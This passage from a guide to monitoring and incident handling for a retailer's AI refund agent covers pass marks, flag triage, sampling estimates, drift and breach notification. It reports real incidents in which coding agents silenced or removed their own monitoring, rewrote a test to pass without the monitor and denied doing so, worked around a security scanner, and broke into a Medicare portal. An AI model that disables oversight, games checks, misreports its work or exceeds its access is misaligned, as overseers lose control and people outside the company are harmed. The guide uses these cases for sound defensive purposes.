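The retailer should run each test through every route the coverage audit found, including any mobile app or scheduled job that can reach the refund service. It should check the ledger again the next day, because a queue may retry a refused payment overnight. It should also switch off each detector in turn and confirm that the harness holds, refuses or allows the action as planned.

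Running the same attacks without the guardrail shows how much of the protection comes from the guardrail. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that a set of fixed attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no added defence, so any guardrail tested on them would have looked nearly perfect. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) argues that separating a guardrail's own refusals from other refusals lowers published safety figures but makes them more accurate.

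A ledger can't show whether a reply caused harm, so many tests use a judge model to grade replies, but that model can fail too. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the judge model refused to assess 240 of 8,003 responses, mostly from successful attacks. Counting those responses as safe would have understated the success rate of one kind of attack by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence. A person should grade any reply the judge model refuses to assess.

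### Launch checklist

The retailer should write down its pass marks before it sees the test results. The numbers below are examples for its refund agent, and a bank or a hospital would need stricter ones.

| What to measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| False alarms in ordinary sessions | At most 19 of 3,000 harmless sessions flagged, which puts the true rate below about 1% |
| False alarms on lookalikes | At most 5% of harmless messages that resemble violations |
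| Fairness | No language or dialect group with more than 1.5 times the average false-positive rate |
| Recall | At least 180 of 200 violations caught for each rule that relies on a detector |
| Workload | Expected flags per day within what reviewers can read, even at twice the expected violation rate |
| Shadow running | 14 days, including a sale, with every repeated false alarm explained and fixed |
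| Red-team testing | 40 hours of adaptive attempts with no forbidden refund or email |
| Routes | On every route, one forbidden action refused and one permitted action completed |
| Refused actions | No trace of any refused action in the payment ledger or mail log after 24 hours |
| Detector outage | The planned fallback in every test |
| Delay | At most 1.5 seconds added to 95% of requests |
| Useful work | Share of ordinary tasks completed within two percentage points of the share without guardrails |
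| Reversal | Previous version restored within five minutes in a rehearsal |

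## Handling alerts, incidents and change in production

If the retailer handles a million messages a day, the detector from the earlier calculation raises 10,890 flags daily. Reading them all at two minutes each would take 363 hours. If each reviewer spent six hours a day on flags, the retailer would need about 60 reviewers, mostly to read harmless messages. Software therefore has to handle most of the flags, so that people review only those where their judgement could change the outcome.

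### Working through the flags

Many flags need no reviewer because the harness has already replaced the bad reply. A second detector can clear many of the others. Suppose a judge model rereads all 10,890 flagged messages, confirms 90% of the 900 real violations and clears 95% of the 9,990 false alarms. About 1,310 flags remain, which would take about 44 hours to read. The judge also wrongly clears 90 real violations, so staff should read a sample of the cleared messages. If they read 200 a day, they would find about two of the 90.

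Grouping repeated alerts reduces the work further. If the retailer starts selling a milk jug called the Crazy Cow, the guard model may flag every reply that mentions it. If this produces 300 flags, a reviewer can read a few, fix the cause and close the whole group. The reviewer should choose flags from different sessions, because the group could also include a real insult to a customer.

The remaining flags need an order. The detector's score is a poor guide, because it reflects how likely a violation is and not how much harm it would do. The retailer could rank flags by the possible harm and the time left to prevent it:

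| Priority | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A burst of forbidden refunds, or customer data emailed to a stranger | On-call engineer within 15 minutes, with authority to switch off the tool |
| 2 | A refund waiting for approval | Support manager within two hours |
| 3 | A reply that may have promised the wrong return period | Reviewer the same day |
| 4 | A customer who swears, or a jailbreak attempt that failed | Weekly count, with a sample for a person to read |

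The reviewer needs to see the trace next to the flag, including the earlier turns, the tool results and the policy version in force. The reviewer then records the flag as a real violation, a false alarm or the result of an unclear rule. Unclear rules go back to their owners for rewriting. Real violations and false alarms go into the test set, and a real violation may also mean contacting the customer.

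These decisions can also help improve the threshold. Every reviewed flag scored above the current threshold, so the decisions show the effect of raising it but not of lowering it. To learn the effect of lowering it, staff have to read some items that scored just below. Mixing unflagged items into the queue without marking them also shows whether reviewers are simply agreeing with the detector.

Some alerts come from the model's provider. OpenAI, for example, checks whether agents running on some of its APIs are interpreting users' instructions properly, such as when they handle sensitive data or delete things. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells customers whose requests are blocked to stop further actions, avoid automatic retries, keep the identifiers and tool records, and compare what the agent did with what it was meant to do. A flag isn't proof that the agent did anything wrong. The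 notification contains only an identifier, and the alert the customer then retrieves may give no reason. Even when the alert is marked as having paused the request, the agent may have kept going, so customers have to check their own records. Coverage depends on the API. OpenAI can stop some conversations automatically, only sends alerts about others, and doesn't apply this monitoring to its Chat Completions API.

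### Estimating what the detectors missed

To estimate misses, staff have to read randomly chosen sessions that no detector flagged. Complaints are not enough, because a customer who received a refund by mistake has little reason to complain.

Suppose the retailer had 100,000 unflagged sessions last month. Reviewers read 2,000 of them and find two violations, a rate of 0.1%, which suggests about 100 missed violations in all. Because two is such a small count, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.24 to 7.2. Scaled up 50 times to cover all the sessions, that is roughly 12 to 360 missed violations.

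That uncertainty also affects the recall estimate. If reviewers also confirmed violations in 300 flagged sessions, estimated recall is 300 / (300 + 100), or 75%, but the range is 45% to 96%. Reading 8,000 sessions and finding eight violations would give the same estimate of 100 misses with a narrower range, about 43 to 197. At three minutes per session, reading the larger sample would take 400 hours instead of 100.

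The retailer can find more violations in the same reading time by concentrating on risky sessions. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 sessions included a refund. Reviewers read 1,000 of these and find eight violations, then read 1,000 of the other 95,000 and find one. The retailer has to scale up each group separately, which gives an estimate of 8 × 5 + 1 × 95 = 135 violations. Pooling the results as nine in 2,000 would give 450, more than three times as many. The single violation found among the ordinary sessions accounts for 95 of the 135, so that part of the estimate is very uncertain.

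Reviewers also miss violations. If a manager plants ten known violations in the sample and the reviewers catch eight, the real total is probably about a quarter higher than their count.

Even well-funded developers have needed this kind of search. According to the news site The Next Web, OpenAI and Anthropic found incidents of agents breaking out of their intended limits through manual audits and outside researchers, never through automated detection. Anthropic's audit covered 141,006 evaluation runs and began only after OpenAI made its first incident public.

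### When results drift

A detector that passed every test may perform badly three months later even if nobody has changed it. Red Hat lists three common causes: a model update, a change in the format of a tool's response, and a shift in the data the agent encounters. Baselines like the one for hourly refunds can reveal such changes. Different changes show up in different measures, and Microsoft recommends keeping baselines for tool calls, retrieval, token use and evaluation scores.

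| Change | Likely effect | Where it shows first |
|---|---|---|
| New model behind the agent | Different wording, more or fewer tool calls | Tool calls and tokens per session |
| New version of a guard or judge | Different verdicts on the same text | A fixed set of labelled examples |
| New tool, or new format for a tool's results | Actions without checks, missing facts | Tool calls with no matching check, failed lookups |
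| Changed company policy | Correct replies flagged, outdated ones passed | Share of correct flags for that rule |
| New kind of attack | More misses | The random sample and red-team tests |
| New group of customers | More false alarms | Flag rate by language and product |

The fixed set helps to distinguish a change in the guard from a change in live traffic, which look alike on a dashboard. Suppose the retailer runs the same 300 labelled messages through its guard every night. If the verdicts change, the guard or its settings must have changed, because the messages haven't. If the verdicts stay the same but live flags double, the cause is more likely to be the customers or the agent.

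The retailer should also change one thing at a time. If a new model and a new returns policy go live on the same morning and flags increase, nobody can easily tell which change caused the increase or which to reverse.

### One incident, from complaint to new rule

In one of Red Hat's examples, an agent told a customer that the refund period was 90 days when it was 30. The customer returned a $280 product on day 47, and the company had to honour the promise. Red Hat argues that a judge model with access to the policy would have caught the error. Suppose the retailer already has such a judge and the same thing still happens.

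On 20 May, a customer complains that staff have refused to take back a toaster delivered on 1 April. She says the agent told her she had 90 days to return it.

1. **Save the evidence.** The investigator finds the session through her account and exempts it from scheduled deletion. The trace confirms that on 4 April the agent promised her 90 days.
2. **Find where the number came from.** The retrieval span lists two passages. One is the ordinary 30-day rule. The other, P-31, gives business customers 90 days. It entered the knowledge source on 30 March, when a colleague connected a folder of documents for trade sales.
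3. **Test the explanation.** The investigator reruns the model on the recorded context ten times with P-31 and ten times without it. The reply promises 90 days in eight of the runs with the passage and in none of the others.
4. **Find out why the check passed it.** The judge's record shows a pass. The harness had given the judge the retrieved passages as the policy in force, so the judge compared the reply with the same wrong text that had misled the agent.
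5. **Stop further harm.** An engineer removes the trade folder from searches for ordinary customers.
6. **Look for other victims.** A search for P-31 finds 412 sessions since 30 March. In 57 of them the agent promised 90 days to an ordinary customer. The retailer decides to honour all 57 promises and writes to those customers.
7. **Change the rule.** The harness will now take the return period from a record that the policy's owner approves, choosing the one for that type of customer. Code will hold any reply that states a different period.
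8. **Test the change.** On the old sessions, the new rule catches all 57 bad replies. It also flags three correct ones that repeated a customer's mistaken claim about 90 days in order to correct it, so the engineer sends replies that mention two periods to the judge. The test set gains the toaster conversation and one with a business customer who really does have 90 days.

Random sampling might have exposed the problem sooner. There were about 85,000 sessions in those 51 days, so a reviewer who read 200 a week at random would have had roughly a 62% chance of seeing at least one of the 57.

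### What companies report from live use

Grafana Labs, which sells monitoring software, recounts in *How to build a trust platform for your agent* (2026) that its own agent, Grafana Assistant, went from an internal hackathon project to general release in a little over six months. As several teams changed the agent's prompt, tools and harness, reviewing their contributions "became a nightmare".

Grafana Labs recommends starting by recording cost, delay and errors, and reading a handful of conversations. The next step is to add automatic checks on live traffic, some using text patterns and others using judge models. If scores collapse after an update, the software alerts an on-call engineer, who can reverse the update. The company cautions that general-purpose judges for qualities such as helpfulness can be unreliable, and suggests writing judges for the particular agent.

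Conversations with low scores go into a collection, where a person or an agent annotates them for the test suite. Developers can require every proposed change to pass that suite before release. The post describes a sensible order of work, but it also promotes the product Grafana Labs was releasing. It gives no alert volumes, error rates or savings, so it is not evidence of how well the checks perform.

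OpenAI has released figures on its monitor for internal coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that an early version covered tens of millions of runs in five months and that the latest version reviewed each run within 30 minutes of completion. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. About 1,000 moderate alerts went to human reviewers, according to AI News, and many came from deliberate tests. Even with only ten million runs, that is about one moderate alert per 10,000 runs. A team could easily read that many, but the low count doesn't show how much the monitor missed.

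Codenotary, another vendor, reports a far higher rate. Techzine's *New AI runtime risks demand large-scale AI runtime telemetry* cites the company's figures of more than three million agent interactions a day across its customers, with about 7% flagged. That is about 210,000 flags a day, which would take 7,000 hours to read at two minutes each. Codenotary also counts excessive token use and unusual retries, so the two companies' rates measure different things. Without an error rate, it's impossible to tell how many flags were real problems.

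Most evidence on how widely companies do this work also comes from vendors. *Grafana launches six AI tools for development teams* (Tarre, 2026) cites a Grafana Labs survey in which 57% of practitioners said they were implementing observability for their own AI systems "in some form". That could mean anything from a cost dashboard to checks on every reply.

Two organisations have described pausing work after incidents. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in a cyber test acted against real people, beyond the remit of their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and set three conditions for resuming: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during each run, and a review of how it designs the tests. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model after several incidents. In one, the model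 worked around a security scanner through steps that could each look acceptable alone. The company then turned its incidents into tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. The retailer could also write down its conditions for restarting the agent, because an outage creates pressure to switch it back on.

### Keeping the agent away from its own monitoring

These procedures depend on the monitoring staying on. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened their own monitoring during ordinary engineering work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) dates the first case to 3 October and the discovery of the second to 6 October.

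*OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes how each happened. In the first case, a researcher had told an agent not to post in Slack while searching it for employee feedback. When the safety monitor stalled, the agent first concluded that this instruction didn't cover automatic safety alerts, then decided that it did. One of its subagents emptied the lists of people who receive alerts. The monitor kept recording findings but notified nobody.

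In the second case, a user asked an agent to copy part of a program from a reference version without changing the existing tools. The agent removed the monitor and replaced the test that required monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, the agent denied it.

OpenAI's systems did not stop either run automatically, and neither incident was rated severe enough to page the security team at once. In several other cases, the company had seen a monitored agent launch a new deployment with monitoring turned off. It has since updated its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case for each type of workload and to shut down those that fall short. OpenAI doesn't yet have a "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour.

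The retailer's returns agent has three tools and can't edit its own monitoring. A coding agent that the retailer's engineers use to maintain the harness might be able to, and it could do so while tidying up. Several precautions follow fairly directly from OpenAI's two cases:

- The agent's account can add records but can't delete them or edit detectors, thresholds or lists of alert recipients.
- A person outside the project approves any change to the monitoring or to the tests that protect it.
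- The deployment system refuses to start an agent without monitoring, including one that another agent launches.
- Every day, a script plants a harmless test violation and confirms that the alert reaches a person. In the first OpenAI case, checking only that the monitor was running would have found nothing wrong.
- The daily comparison of refund spans with the payment system's list runs as a separate job that the agent can't change.

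Nobody should treat an agent's statement that monitoring is on as evidence that it is. Such precautions are likely to become more important, since the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### Who to tell, and how fast

Some incidents affect people outside the company, who can't protect themselves until they hear what happened. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages released to parliament.

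| Date | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after a review of old runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
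| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still said that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

The longest delay came before anyone at OpenAI had documented the breach, and only better detection can shorten that delay. After documenting it, OpenAI took another 29 days to email the agency. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, which the agency checked once a day, so it waited almost 36 hours. A phone call to the agency's security staff might have saved most of that time. The agency could also have saved it by monitoring the inbox around the clock.

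The retailer should decide in advance whom it would tell. For customers in the EU, the GDPR sets some of the deadlines.

| Incident | Whom to tell | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| The agent emails one customer's order details to another | The data protection authority, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| The same, with a high risk to the customer | The customer as well | Without undue delay |
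| A vendor discovers a breach of the retailer's stored traces | The vendor must tell the retailer | Without undue delay |
| The agent gets into another company's system | That company's security team, by phone and in writing | The same day, as good practice |
| The agent promises the wrong return period | The customers who received the promise | Before they rely on it, if possible |

The EU AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days and sooner after a death. The returns agent normally isn't a high-risk system. Contracts and insurance policies may set shorter deadlines than the law.

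The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach includes weekends. If a reviewer confirms at six on Friday evening that the agent has sent a customer's address to a stranger, the retailer has until six on Monday evening to report it. The reviewer therefore needs the phone number of someone who can decide on Saturday whether to report the breach.
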